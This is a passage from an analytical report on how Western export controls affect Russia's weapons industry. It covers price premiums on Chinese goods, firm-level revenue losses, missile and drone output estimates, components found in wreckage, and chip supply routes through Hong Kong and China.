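Overcharging is only one possible reason for the doubling. A unit price is an average over everything that shares a customs code, so it also changes when the mix of goods changes. For example, a buyer who orders nine ordinary bearings at $2 each and one precision bearing at $20 pays an average of $3.80. If the next order has seven ordinary bearings and three precision ones at the same prices, the average almost doubles to $7.40. A Russian arms industry that used to get its precision parts from Germany or Sweden might well now order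 China's best.

The bias can also run the other way. If Russia now receives worse goods under the same code, an unchanged unit price hides a real loss. Simola tried to limit the problem by dropping products whose prices to Russia and to other buyers already differed widely in 2021. This did not change the medians for China. For Turkey, the price rise went from 80% to 79% for Russia and from 19% to 26% for other buyers. Differences in the mix of goods that already existed in 2021 are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap, but the test cannot rule out a later shift in what Russia ordered.

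Unit prices also do not show who receives the price difference. A Chinese manufacturer may be charging more for its own product because its competitors have left, or a reseller may be adding a markup for the risk of passing on a European product. Simola's data were not enough to separate the two cases.

Among CHP goods, Russia pays China the smallest premiums on integrated circuits and network equipment and the largest on machine tools, where the premium settled near 300% in 2025. Russia used to buy these machines overwhelmingly from the coalition. It now has almost no supplier besides China, and its orders are too small to give it bargaining power. By contrast, dozens of traders can offer the same standard microcontroller, and competition among them may hold their margins down. But the premiums are least informative for chips, because they come from declared exports, and the October 2026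 estimates suggest that exporters left most of Hong Kong's chip sales to Russia undeclared. Traders who hide shipments presumably charge for the risk, so Russia probably pays more for its chips than the export reports suggest.

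## Company records and weapons output: what the losses did to Russian production

Russian customs records include the importing firm's tax number, so researchers can link lost imports to the accounts of the firm that used to buy them. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) does this using the accounts of more than two million firms. Those that had imported soon-to-be-banned goods before the war lost about 14% of their revenue relative to similar firms. Yet Russia's arms industry has grown since 2022, and by Ukrainian estimates its missile plants are now meeting or exceeding most of their production targets. Both can be true, but they don't show how many weapons the controls have prevented Russia from making.

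### The records

No existing list showed which country had banned which product and when, so the four economists built one from the Russian trade platform Alta.ru and the sanctioning countries' legal texts. It covers 35 countries, 50 start dates and about 72,000 "country-product varieties". A variety is one ten-digit product code from one country, so German pumps and Japanese pumps count separately. The bans covered 36% of Russia's pre-war imports by value. The EU and British lists are nearly the same, but the EU's has little in common with Taiwan's. These differences weaken the sanctions, but they let the researchers compare a product from a country that banned it with the same product from one that did not.

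Egorov and colleagues linked this list to four sets of Russian records. The customs data cover 2019 to 2023 and give each shipment's value, weight, shipping country and country of manufacture. The annual accounts cover 2017 to 2023. Railway records show which firms send goods to each other, and a state register shows which firms win government contracts. The researchers searched the register for terms such as *gosoboronzakaz* (state defence order) and identified 24,240 firms that had supplied something under a military contract since 2012.

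Russian law lets firms withhold accounts that may contain state secrets. The number of firms reporting stayed between 2.2 and 2.3 million, so firms did not stop reporting in large numbers, but the total is too large to show whether a few dozen missile plants did.

### How the comparison works

Suppose that after the invasion Russia's imports of German pumps, which the EU banned, fell from $100 million to $36 million. Its imports of German medicines, which the EU did not ban, fell from $100 million to $80 million. Pump imports fell by 64%, but some of that would have happened anyway, because blocked payments and broken freight links hurt medicines too. Without a ban, pumps would presumably also have fallen to $80 million. The effect of the ban is therefore

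1 − (36 ÷ 80) = 55%

The figures are invented except for the 55%, which is the study's result from a difference-in-differences regression (coefficient −0.802). The regression also compares German pumps with pumps from countries that did not ban them, in case Russia wanted fewer pumps overall. The method assumes that banned and unbanned imports would have moved in parallel without the bans, as they did from 2019 to 2021.

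Including Chinese and Turkish pumps would distort this comparison. If the German ban sent Russian buyers to Turkey, Turkish sales would rise because of the ban and make the German fall look too large. The main estimate therefore leaves out banned products shipped from ten countries friendly to Russia. Including them raises the estimated fall from 55% to 62%, which is why the Bank of Finland's edition of the paper by Egorov and colleagues gives 55% in the abstract and 62% in the non-technical summary. The 55% figure is better because it avoids the distortion. A June 2025 draft of the paper gave 60%, so a difference of a few points is not very important.

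### From banned imports to total imports

The direct loss grew from 32% in the second quarter of 2022 to 72% at the end of 2023. Meanwhile, imports of banned products from the ten friendly countries rose by an average of 138%. Customs forms record both where goods were made and where they were shipped from, so Egorov and colleagues could separate re-exports from substitution. Almost all of the increase was re-exports, and about two-thirds of it was goods made in the sanctioning countries.

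That result needs some care when applied to chips, because relocated production is counted as substitution, and re-exports would look smaller than they were if traders hid the goods' Western origin.

Re-exports and substitution made up for about half of the loss. Total imports of sanctioned products, from all countries together, fell by 27% relative to other products. Other versions of the estimate range widely:

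| Method | Fall in total imports of sanctioned products |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, by value | 27% |
| Main estimate, by weight | 24% |
| Comparing months around each product's first ban | 18% |
| Counting only quarters with some imports | 13% |
| Exporters' reports instead of Russian records, end of 2023 | 39% |

All the estimates show a fall, but its size depends on the method. The regressions also give every product equal weight, so a rarely ordered valve counts as much as a processor, and the 27% figure is therefore not the fall in Russia's total spending.

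The price per kilogram of sanctioned products did not rise relative to other products. This is compatible with the high premiums on Chinese goods, because those goods often start from a lower price. The paper also raises the possibility that Russia received lower-quality goods.

### From imports to revenue

A firm counts as "exposed" if it imported at least one soon-to-be-banned variety between January 2019 and February 2022, as only 2.5% of firms did. The regression compares their revenue with that of other firms, controlling for industry, whether a firm imports or exports, and sanctions on the firm itself. The average coefficient is −0.137, or a revenue loss of 12.8%, slightly less than the 14% in the abstract. The loss was about as large in 2023 as in 2022, so exposed firms had not recovered by the second year.

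Revenue is measured in roubles, so higher prices could hide a fall in production. But exposed firms also spent 14% less on materials, and the weight of goods reaching them by rail fell by 16%. The weight they sent out by rail did not change, which the authors attribute to products too light and valuable to go by rail. That is plausible, but it means the rail data are evidence of a fall in inputs, not in output.

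The losses also differ by industry. Firms in science and technology lost 17.6%. The abstract describes the declines in manufacturing as similar, but the paper's coefficients for manufacturers add up to −0.063 (−0.121 + 0.058), a decline of about 6%, compared with about 15% for wholesalers. Weapons plants are manufacturers, so 6% may be a better guide to their losses than the headline figure.

In industries with more exposure, total revenue fell and fewer new firms appeared, so rivals did not take over all the lost business. Exposed firms won 31% less in government contracts by value, or about 23% less after adjusting for rivals that gained. Firms whose suppliers were exposed lost a further 7% or so. Exposed firms that found a new import route coped best. Those that did not import banned goods through friendly countries after the invasion had a loss of 21.7%. Some of the gap between the two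 groups may reflect differences that existed before they looked for a route, since a firm with urgent orders and cash has more reason to look for one.

Exposed firms with military contracts lost about as much revenue as other exposed firms, with a margin of error of roughly five percentage points. But a company can count as a military contractor by selling the army almost anything, and some of the most secret plants may be missing from the data. Egorov and colleagues also studied goods that Ukrainian intelligence had linked to Russian weapons, either as parts or as machines for making them. Imports of these goods did not fall relative to unsanctioned goods and may have risen. Semiconductor imports reached about twice their 2021 value. The controls therefore reduced the supply of many industrial goods and hurt the firms that used them, but the study did not find that they reduced the supply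 of the parts most important to weapons.

These company data end in December 2023, so they cannot show whether firms later found better suppliers or whether the threats against foreign banks that began that month made matters worse.

### What the weapons plants produce

Most of the detailed estimates of Russian weapons output come from Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR. Shumlianskyi (2026), in *How many more missiles does Russia have*, and The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026) give these figures for 2026:

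| Missile | Output | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Iskander-M (ballistic) | 65 in July | 60 a month |
| RM-48U (air-defence missile adapted for ground targets) | about 40 a month | 40 a month |
| Kh-101 (cruise, launched from bombers) | 87 in July | 72 a month |
| Kalibr (cruise, launched from ships) | 29 in July | 26 a month |
| Onyx (anti-ship, also used against land targets) | more than 55, January to July | 60 a year |
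| Zircon (hypersonic) | more than 30, January to July | 36 a year |
| Kinzhal (hypersonic, launched from aircraft) | suspended | none; capacity of 10 a month in April |

Russia makes far more drones, about 10,000 a month according to The New Voice of Ukraine, mainly in the Alabuga industrial zone in Tatarstan. That total includes unarmed decoys and reconnaissance drones. About 4,000 are jet-powered and 2,000 are the standard propeller-driven Geran-2, a Russian version of the Iranian Shahed, so calling all 10,000 "attack drones" would be a large overstatement.

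Evidence of growth is patchier than these snapshots. *Russia Sustaining War Machine Despite Western Sanctions* (Kuzio, 2026) cites the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's finding that Russia's arms industry has expanded since 2022. In June 2026 the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua reported HUR's estimate that output of the RM-48U had more than doubled. One series, for the Su-34 bomber, covers the early war years. Deliveries rose from 8 in 2022 to 11 in 2023 and 12–14 in 2024, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua, and HUR now puts the maximum at 15 a year. This growth is steady but slow for a country that is losing these aircraft in combat.

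HUR is Ukrainian, and Ukraine has reasons to stress Russian strength when it asks for air defences. Launch counts are a partial check on its figures. Shumlianskyi counts 529 Kh-101s fired between the start of 2026 and 27 August, and puts the earlier reserve at 150. Even if Russia used all of that reserve, its factories must have built about 380 more, or almost 50 a month. This is well below the 87 reported for July, but it rules out a collapse in production.

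Russia was still assembling its most heavily used cruise missile, the Kh-101, four years into the controls. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, said that three Kh-101s that hit Kyiv and its region on 14 May 2026 came from a batch made in roughly the second quarter of the year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian Shahed drones increasingly rely on Chinese parts* (2026). They were therefore probably no more than about six weeks old, although new missiles can contain old chips.

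Missile counts also don't measure quality. HUR describes Kh-101s that failed to separate cleanly from the bomber, so whole batches had to go back to the factory. The New Voice of Ukraine attributes the suspension of Kinzhal production to poor accuracy, while Shumlianskyi says Russia moved rocket fuel and other resources to higher-priority ballistic missiles. Neither explanation for the suspension involves a shortage of foreign parts.

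### Why both findings can be true

The import data are consistent with weapons plants getting scarce parts first. Purchases of parts for weapons held steady while those of other sanctioned goods fell, so other users bore most of the loss. Some chips that reach missile factories may be ones that makers of medical equipment or industrial controls could not get. If so, the export controls damage the Russian economy more than they damage the missile programme.

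A relative loss can also go with absolute growth. Suppose that wartime orders raise the revenue of most firms in an industry by 50%, and that a firm short of imported parts grows by only 30%. Its loss is

1 − (1.30 ÷ 1.50) = 13%

The measured effect is about that size, and the firm still produces much more than it did before the war. Egorov and colleagues do not try to explain why the Russian economy as a whole performed fairly well.

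Government money supports this growth. According to KSE Institute's *Sanctions and the Russian Economy* (2026), federal spending in the first half of 2026 was 16% higher than a year earlier because planned military cuts proved impossible, even though the economy was stagnating. An arms plant with a guaranteed budget can pay a premium that would put a civilian firm out of business. In that case, sanctions raise the government's costs without reducing the number of missiles Russia makes.

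The hardest problem is that nobody knows how many weapons Russia would have built without the controls. If it would have built 65 Iskander-Ms in July 2026 anyway, the controls prevented none, but if it would have built 90, they prevented more than a quarter. Beating the plan of 60 does not show that the controls had no effect, since the planners presumably knew which parts they could get.

Comparing firms only partly solves this, because it misses any effect that sanctions had on all firms alike. That effect could be harmful, such as higher interest rates or a shortage of machines across whole industries, or it could be helpful. *The Gift of Sanctions*, a working paper from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, questions the reasoning behind claims that the sanctions worked and argues that, despite the shock and the costs, they were in effect a gift to Russia. Revenue fell in exposed industries,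 which is evidence against that view where imported inputs matter, but this does not rule out a gain elsewhere in the economy.

A parts shortage could still show up in weapons output if production stalled. HUR believes that Russian arms plants are working near their maximum capacity, and Shumlianskyi notes that output of most missiles has been fairly stable for some time. Something is therefore limiting production, but it could be machine tools, rocket fuel, skilled workers or money as easily as chips. A parts shortage would probably show up early in Kh-101 launches, because Russia holds no more than about 100 of these missiles and fired 119 in July. Launches would have to fall once the factories had used up their own stores of components. The factories built 87 that month, which is no sign of such a shortage.

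## Wreckage: which parts are found in Russian weapons

Debris from Russian weapons shows which foreign parts reached an arms plant and, in some cases, when they were made. According to Shumlianskyi's *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology*, by May 2026 Chinese parts made up 65% of the foreign electronics identified in the Geran-2, Russia's most-used long-range attack drone. But in two newer jet-powered drones that Ukraine brought down in August and September, American parts made up 78% and 70%. Russia seems to have found Chinese substitutes for much of the electronics in its older drone but for little of it in the newest ones. Each figure comes from a small number of wrecks, so this conclusion is tentative.

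### How investigators read a wreck

Electronic components usually carry the maker's logo and a part number, and often a production date code. Ukrainian specialists take the wreckage apart, photograph the circuit boards and look up the markings. They also record serial numbers, which help manufacturers find out who bought the parts. Vlasiuk, the sanctions commissioner, said in April 2026 that Ukraine had already sent out dozens, if not hundreds, of serial numbers that year, according to Radio Svoboda's *Це вже навіть не смішно* (2026).

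HUR publishes its findings on the War & Sanctions website, which had listed 5,816 foreign components from 202 weapons systems by August 2026, according to B4Ukraine's *78% of Iskander Navigation Microelectronics Are US-Origin*. Ukrainian prosecutors told the Kyiv Independent that investigators had identified more than 16,000, well over twice as many (*Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine*, 2026).

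Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, does similar work with the Ukrainian authorities. It published its findings in *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Conflict Armament Research and Hayes, 2025). By 2025 its staff had documented more than 12,000 components and sent manufacturers over 1,500 requests to trace them. They found no direct evidence for Raimondo's account of Russians stripping chips from dishwashers and refrigerators, although most of the parts were ordinary commercial ones.

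Date codes commonly have four digits, two for the year and two for the week. One power diode, which investigators attributed to the American company Vishay, had the code 2607, for the seventh week of 2026. In mid-August, about six months later, Ukraine shot down the Geran-4 drone that contained it. A chip in the same drone had STMicroelectronics markings, a date code for the sixth week of 2026 and an inscription showing assembly in Malaysia.

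Only 12 of the nearly 100 foreign parts in that wreck showed when they were made. Seven dated from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024, so none of the 12 came from a pre-war stockpile. The others could be older, but the recent dates are strong evidence that Russia was still getting new Western-branded chips four years into the controls.

Recent dates may also indicate weakness. A plant that installs chips within months of their production may hold so few in reserve that an interruption in supply would quickly affect it. Conflict Armament Research applied similar reasoning to whole missiles in *Dating newly produced Russian missiles used in Kyiv attacks*. Russia was firing Kh-101s soon after building them, which the organisation took as a likely sign of strain in production and component supply.

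### Old and new drones

Four wrecks of newer Geran models give these counts:

| Drone | Foreign parts identified | American | Chinese | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geran-3, published by April 2026 | 45 | about half | 8 (18%) | RBC-Ukraine |
| Geran-4, downed in August 2026 | 98 | 76 (78%) | 10 (10%) | Shumlianskyi |
| Geran-5, downed in September 2026 | 115 | 81 (70%) | 11 (10%) | Shumlianskyi |
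| Geran-5 variant K5-K, autumn 2026 | 93 | 52 (56%) | 10 (11%) | UA.News |

The last count comes from HUR, as reported in UA.News' *Most of the foreign components of the new Russian Gerani-5 were manufactured*. The K5-K, a smaller version, came down almost intact in a field.

The parts in the Geran-2 changed gradually. *Western-Made Parts in Russian Drones* (Daly, 2026) compares a drone that hit the Kyiv region in February 2025 with one that hit Ivano-Frankivsk in March 2026. Chinese products had replaced some of the simpler parts. Others were the same Western model from a later batch. For example, an interface converter from the British company FTDI dated from 2023 in the first drone and from 2025 in the second. The later drone also had an Analog Devices chip from November 2025 and an STM32 microcontroller from July 2025.

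One plausible reason for the gap between models is that Russian engineers have had longer to work on the Geran-2. Russia has mass-produced it since 2023 and builds thousands a month, so they have had both a reason and an opportunity to redesign its boards around Chinese chips. A new processor usually requires new software and testing, which a plant rushing a new model into service might put off. If this explanation is right, the Geran-4 and Geran-5 may also switch to Chinese chips in a year or two.

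The parts also vary by factory. Ukrainian intelligence compared two Geran-2s from 2025, one from Alabuga and one from the Kupol plant in Izhevsk. The Alabuga drone had 294 foreign parts and the Kupol drone had 112, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Russian drones exploit European technologies to strike Ukraine, and beyond*. The Kupol drone relied more on Chinese products, while the Alabuga drone used more Russian-built units, which contained many American, European, Japanese and Taiwanese chips.

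### American chips on Chinese boards

Chinese firms now build complete electronic units for Russian drones. Shumlianskyi reports that a Chinese manufacturer made the flight computers in the Geran-4 and Geran-5 specifically for Alabuga, using Western components. The Geran-5's power distribution unit is also Chinese and built to Alabuga's specifications, whereas the equivalent unit in the Geran-2 from 2025 was Russian-made. Assembly has therefore moved to China, but many of the chips are still American.

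Other units are themselves Chinese products. Both new drones use a modem from Shenzhen Xingkai Technology to send video and receive commands. The Insider found that the company had offered 500 modems, for about $3 million, to a purported supplier of Alabuga. Substitution has gone furthest in satellite-navigation antennas. A Geran relies on a multi-element antenna to keep its satellite signal when Ukraine tries to jam it, and Nordsint's *Geraniums in Bloom* (2026) says that a 16-element version can resist jamming from 15 sources. Nordsint traced such antennas to the Chinese company Harxon. The K5-K carried what HUR called a localised copy of a Harxon model, so Russia is now replacing Chinese antennas with its own copies. Only two of the 15 components in an earlier Chinese-marked antenna were American, according to Babel's *For the first time, Indian parts were discovered in Russian weapons*.

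Russia used to buy complete engines from China, but Alabuga now assembles the Geran-5's engine from Chinese parts. The engine's electronic control unit still contains chips from Analog Devices and Texas Instruments.

A Western chip that enters Russia on a Chinese board can be missing from trade statistics for chips. An Austrian motion sensor may be an example. Its maker, ams-OSRAM, delivered it to a Hong Kong company in July 2024, and it went on to a Chinese firm that ams-OSRAM regarded as the final user. Ukrainian investigators later found it in a drone, inside a servo drive, the motor unit that moves the control surfaces. Leaked Russian customs records showed no ams-OSRAM products after early 2024, so the Kyiv Independent concluded that the sensor had probably entered Russia inside the Chinese-made servo.

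The total numbers point the same way. Vlasiuk gave a rough estimate that Russia received 2.2 million imported electronic components in 2025, according to Kyiv Independent's *American, European microchips found in Russia's latest missile-like drone* (2026). But Russia launched more than 32,000 Gerans at Ukraine that year. Even with only the Kupol drone's 112 foreign parts each, they would have needed

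32,000 × 112 = 3.6 million

parts, before counting any missiles. Either the estimate is too low or many of the parts arrived inside finished units, and both may be true. The imports of chips that customs records show are therefore probably an undercount of the chips that reach Russian weapons.

This is harder for the sanctioning states to police than the resale of loose chips. A Chinese electronics manufacturer has an ordinary reason to buy microcontrollers, so its orders look less suspicious than those of a new trading company in Hong Kong.

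### Missiles use more Russian parts

In a sample of 3,211 components, Conflict Armament Research identified 36% of those in Russian missiles as Russian-made, compared with 7% of those in Russian drones. One Kh-69 cruise missile from August 2024 had enough dated parts to show a trend. Russian parts made up 29% of those dated 2021, 90% of those dated 2023 and 94% of those dated 2024. Its builders had apparently combined older foreign chips with new Russian ones, which would make sense if new foreign chips had become harder to get. This is some of the best physical evidence that the controls had an effect, though it comes from a single missile.

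Russian firms replaced some parts more easily than others. They made 30 of the 39 power transistors in the missile's computer and thermal camera, but only 20 of its 71 voltage converters. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Uncovers 100,000 Western Parts Inside Russian Missiles and Drones*, Vlasiuk said in September 2025 that new Iskander missiles had fewer Western parts and more Russian and Belarusian ones than those of 2022. He called the local chips poor but said he had seen no obvious effect on performance.

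American parts still perform the hardest functions. NAKO, a Ukrainian anti-corruption group, examined the Iskander's inertial navigation unit, which works out the missile's position from its own movement. B4Ukraine reports that 78% of the parts NAKO identified were American, including chips that process signals and convert them into digital form. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of only 32 parts, 25 of them American. The finding is still more informative than a count for the whole missile, because the missile needs this unit to hit its target.

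### The disappearance of NXP

NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, is the best test of whether pressure on one company can remove its products from Russian weapons. Its chips were common at the start. Militarnyi's *Dutch-made microelectronics arrives in Russia despite sanctions* cites research by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, that found them in 10 of 27 Russian weapons systems. Dutch News' *Dutch microchips are still ending up in Russian weapons* (2024) reported that Vlasiuk was still showing journalists an NXP chip on a visit to The Hague in June 2024. HUR's website listed 12 Dutch parts from Shahed-type drones, some of them duplicates, including processors, power transistors and a motion sensor.

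In January 2026 Vlasiuk met representatives of NXP, and the company reviewed its internal procedures. By 10 April, investigators had examined a new group of drones and found no NXP parts, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Supplies of drone components to Russia being cut off* (2026). The share of Chinese parts had risen. Militarnyi's *Russia Replaces Dutch Components in Shaheds with Chinese and Taiwanese Ones* quotes Vlasiuk calling the replacements "questionable". Three months later NXP parts were still almost entirely absent, he said in Glavcom's *Тиск спрацював* (2026).

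STMicroelectronics offers a rough comparison. Ukraine gave the company about 50 serial numbers, and Vlasiuk says it dismissed them as belonging to small parts that posed no significant problem. Its chips from late 2025 were in the same drones that had no NXP parts. If Russia had been replacing all European chips, both brands should have become less common. Only NXP's chips did, which is modest evidence that the work with NXP and the Dutch government made a difference.

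The timing is less convincing, because chips in the 2026 wrecks often took four to seven months to get from the factory to a drone over Ukraine. Parts for drones launched in March would mostly have left NXP's control before the January meeting, so either Russia had very small stocks or the decline had begun earlier. Vlasiuk attributes the decline to a year of work with the company and the Dutch government, which would fit an earlier start.

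His account of the earlier situation also changed. In April he said that he was not claiming NXP's parts had always been in the drones, and that it was too early for final conclusions. In July he said they had been very common in all Shaheds. Some Dutch parts were also still in Russian weapons. Vlasiuk says in *Western-made parts keep ending up in Russian and Iranian weapons* that a Lancet, a smaller attack drone, that fell in Kyiv on 16 March contained parts from the Netherlands.

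Russia lost one supplier of good parts, which looks like a success, but it kept building drones with parts from others. Whether this helps Ukraine depends on how often the replacements fail or how much less accurate they make the drones, and investigators can't tell that from markings on a chip. Some of the replacements came from Taiwan, which also belongs to the sanctions coalition, so pressure on a company in one coalition member had partly moved demand to chips from another.

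### How far to trust the counts

Most of these figures come from one or two wrecks that were intact enough to study. Ukraine had shot down two Geran-5s by the end of January 2026, but investigators could identify the parts of only one, and could date just two of its chips. Much larger totals presumably come from multiplying the typical count per weapon by the number of weapons launched. For example, Zelenskyy said the 549 weapons used in one attack in October 2025 contained 102,785 foreign components, or about 187 each.

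A percentage of parts also counts a cheap capacitor the same as a flight processor. In *Американские чипы летят на Украину* (2026), the Ukrainian magazine Focus calculated from HUR's lists that 83.3% of the components in the Kh-101 were American. It counted entries, not weight or cost, and assigned each one to the country where its maker has its headquarters. Suppose a drone has 60 Chinese connectors and resistors, and 40 American chips that steer it. By count it is 60% Chinese, but a ban that stopped only the American chips would ground it.

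A company's headquarters are a poor guide to where its chips were made. The STMicroelectronics part, for example, has Malaysian markings. Brands can also be false, and Conflict Armament Research has confirmed counterfeits with the companies whose names they carried. *Nyugati alkatrészeket találtak a pusztító orosz drónok belsejében* (2026), in the Hungarian newspaper Magyar Hírlap, reports a Ukrainian government estimate that about 30% of the Western-branded chips are counterfeit or illegally made and that the rest are genuine products of Western firms' Asian factories. This figure is second-hand, but if it held for the American-branded parts in the August Geran-4, the number of genuine ones would fall from 76 to roughly 53, or 54% of the total, and the American share would still be the largest.

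Erased markings can cause the opposite error. Russia has reason to hide Western parts, since a readable serial number can expose a supplier, and much less reason to hide Chinese ones. HUR found obscured markings on Texas Instruments processors and Japanese motion sensors in the K5-K. In Conflict Armament Research's sample, a quarter of the parts in Russian drones had no identifiable origin. If many of those were Western, the published counts overstate China's share.

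The officials' headline figures for China measure different things. The 70% in RBC-Ukraine's *Chinese components make up 70% of Russian drones and missiles* (2025) covers drones and missiles together, and Vlasiuk's remarks also included machine tools and chemicals. His 60%, from March 2026, is China's share of all the critical components and production facilities that the Russian arms industry obtains. The 65% from May counts only foreign electronics in one drone model. The apparent fall of ten points in three months, and the rise of five points in the next two, may therefore not reflect any real change in China's share. Interfax-Ukraine's *Around 50 parts in each Shahed manufactured in China and Taiwan* (2026) reports a figure from a state weapons-testing institute that combines China, the main source of substitutes, with Taiwan, a member of the coalition.

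### Iranian and North Korean weapons

Iran and North Korea have been under sanctions much longer than Russia, but their weapons still contain the same kind of parts. American brands made up 48% of the components that Conflict Armament Research documented in Iranian drones, and the same share in North Korean missiles. Iran makes some parts itself, but North Korea does not appear to make any of the chips for its missiles. Although it has been under UN sanctions since 2006, all of the more than 290 components that investigators identified in one of its missiles, mostly from the navigation system, were foreign. Technology now also flows back from Russia, and Vlasiuk reports that Iranian drones have used the Russian Kometa navigation module. These cases suggest that controls on ordinary chips cannot stop a determined state from building some missiles. They are weaker evidence on whether controls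 can limit the number of weapons, since a few hundred missiles need far fewer chips than Russia's tens of thousands of drones. The first sale of a part can also be legal. Two components found among the parts of three North Korean missiles came from a European manufacturer that had lawfully exported them to a distributor in Hong Kong, whose reported customers were wholesalers in China.

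## Tracing supply chains: coalition-brand chips made in Asia

Many of the European-brand chips that reach Russia come from factories outside Europe. The Committee for Freedom in Hong Kong Foundation, an advocacy group, searched customs records for STMicroelectronics products that went to Russia through Hong Kong between March 2022 and February 2024. It found more than 7,600 shipments worth $80.2 million, according to StateWatch's *At Least $200M Worth of Microchips, Military and Dual-Use Equipment Reached Russia*. STMicroelectronics plants in Malaysia, China and Morocco had made the vast majority of the goods. European customs officers cannot inspect a chip that goes from a Malaysian plant to a Hong Kong trader.

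### The Hong Kong customs studies

The foundation's study, *Bypassing the Blockade*, covers CHP items from 23 companies with European headquarters and from five Polish subsidiaries of global groups. It compares Hong Kong and Russian customs data with company registers and Ukraine's lists of recovered parts, and documents deliveries worth more than $200 million. STMicroelectronics had the largest total. Its shipments averaged a little over $10,000 each, and NXP's 3,957 shipments averaged about $6,600, amounts that hardly stand out in Hong Kong's electronics trade.

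A few traders handled much of the business. Woeroon Electronic Sourcing and its sister firm in Shenzhen sent more than 25,000 shipments to Russia, worth $27.9 million, between 2022 and 2024. They ranked among the top five suppliers for 18 of the 28 manufacturers. More than half of the shipments were microchips, according to NAKO's *How Hong Kong Exports European Technology to Russia*. By February 2026 no government had sanctioned Woeroon, and it did not respond to questions from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, according to the consortium's *Hong Kong firms feed European tech to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026).

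The foundation campaigns against the Hong Kong authorities, but its total for STMicroelectronics looks too low, not too high. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024) counted $94 million of the company's goods reaching Russia by all routes in the first ten months of 2023. That is $9.4 million a month, compared with $3.3 million in the Hong Kong study. Some of the difference must be goods that went through mainland China, Turkey or the UAE, and gaps in the Hong Kong records probably explain some of it too.

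Bilousova and colleagues also recorded where each delivery's manufacturer had its headquarters, where the goods were made, where the seller was and where the goods were sent from. For high-priority battlefield items, the shares by value were:

| January to October 2023 | Coalition | Mainland China | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's headquarters | 43.9% | 41.0% | – |
| Place of manufacture | 20.9% | 63.1% | – |
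| Final seller | 9.7% | 38.0% | 30.9% |
| Last place of dispatch | 4.8% | 53.2% | 22.7% |

Almost half of the goods were coalition companies' products, but less than 5% shipped from coalition territory. Factories in third countries made 26.8% of the goods, worth $2.02 billion, for coalition companies, and about two-thirds of that came from China. European and American firms had relied on factories abroad for years, so companies did not move production to avoid the sanctions.

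Other counts from the period also found a gap between where companies are based and where their goods are made. C4ADS, a security research group in Washington, put Hong Kong's microelectronics shipments to Russia at about $528 million in the first half of 2023, most of them made by foreign subsidiaries of American and European companies. The Norwegian Helsinki Committee's *$23.7 Billion in Western companies' goods reaching Russia via China* covers all goods, not only electronics, from April 2022 to July 2024. Goods made in Western countries came to $9.2 billion, and goods that Western companies made elsewhere brought the total to $23.7 billion, so about 60% came from factories outside the West.

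*Russia imports US chips crucial for weapons production* (Krolik and Mozur, 2024), a New York Times investigation, has the largest count of individual deliveries. It covers nearly 800,000 shipments by more than 6,000 companies, worth almost $4 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *$4 billion in restricted US chips flowed to Russia*. The average shipment was worth about $5,000. Three companies at one Hong Kong address had sent $15 million worth of chips. Within a few months of the US Treasury sanctioning one of their Russian customers in July 2023, most of their shipments were going to other Russian buyers. All these studies stop in 2024 or earlier, so they are evidence of how the trade worked then, not of its present size.

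### What STMicroelectronics has moved to China

STMicroelectronics announced its plan to produce chips in China in 2024. According to TrendForce, it would transfer its 40 nm process, which puts permanent memory on the same chip as the processor, to Huahong's plant in Wuxi. Clarke's *ST tips Hua Hong deal to support 'China-for-China' strategy* gave late 2025 as the target for production there. The first deliveries, announced in March 2026, were STM32H7 chips, a high-performance series for industrial and smart-home equipment.

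The move covers only part of the STM32 family so far. STMicroelectronics said some H7 models were in mass production and more would follow by the end of 2026. By then, it also planned to start production in China of the H5 series, for equipment such as pumps and air conditioners, and the entry-level C5 series. Chinese customers can choose between local and foreign-made versions of the same chip.

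Huahong's output cannot explain most of the STM32 chips that Ukraine has found. The foundation's customs data end two years before the first deliveries, so any Chinese-made STM32 chips in the data were presumably packaged in China from wafers made elsewhere. The microcontroller in the August 2026 Geran-4 was marked as assembled in Malaysia. The F4 series, which traders have sold to Russia, is missing from the company's list of series for production in China.

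The move matters more for future supply. Until now, the wafers for STM32 chips have usually come from plants in France or Taiwan, both in the coalition, even when the chips were packaged elsewhere. A coalition government could in principle restrict those wafers. The fully Chinese versions are made entirely outside the coalition, and because their design is identical, a drone maker could use them without changing its software.

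### From a distributor to a drone part

A chip can also reach Russia inside a finished product. In *One European Chip Keeps Turning Up in Russian Drones*, an investigation for the sanctions-research firm Kharon, Tang (2026) used stock-market filings, trade records and government announcements to find routes from an authorised seller to Chinese drone-parts makers with Russian customers.

The longer route begins with Avnet, an American distributor that STMicroelectronics lists as a key partner. Avnet's Hong Kong subsidiary supplies Shenzhen Hobbywing Technology, which makes the electronic speed controllers that regulate drone motors. Hobbywing's purchases from the subsidiary rose from 2.76 million yuan in 2024 to 13.15 million (about $1.95 million) in 2025. Hobbywing attributed the increase to STMicroelectronics microcontrollers.

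Hobbywing sells speed controllers to Nanchang Sanrui, the company behind the T-Motor drone brand. Sanrui bought more than $7 million worth in the first half of 2025. Product specifications showed STM32 chips in at least three T-Motor models. Trade records from 2023 and 2024 show a Sanrui subsidiary, Jiangxi Xintuo, exporting T-Motor products to Russia. At least six of its buyers later came under American and European sanctions. BIS added Xintuo to the Entity List in 2024.

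A shorter route runs through Shenzhen Minhuaxin Technology, which bought more than 2 million yuan worth of propulsion systems from Hobbywing in 2023 and 2024. The EU sanctioned Minhuaxin in June 2026 for supplying a Russian drone producer.

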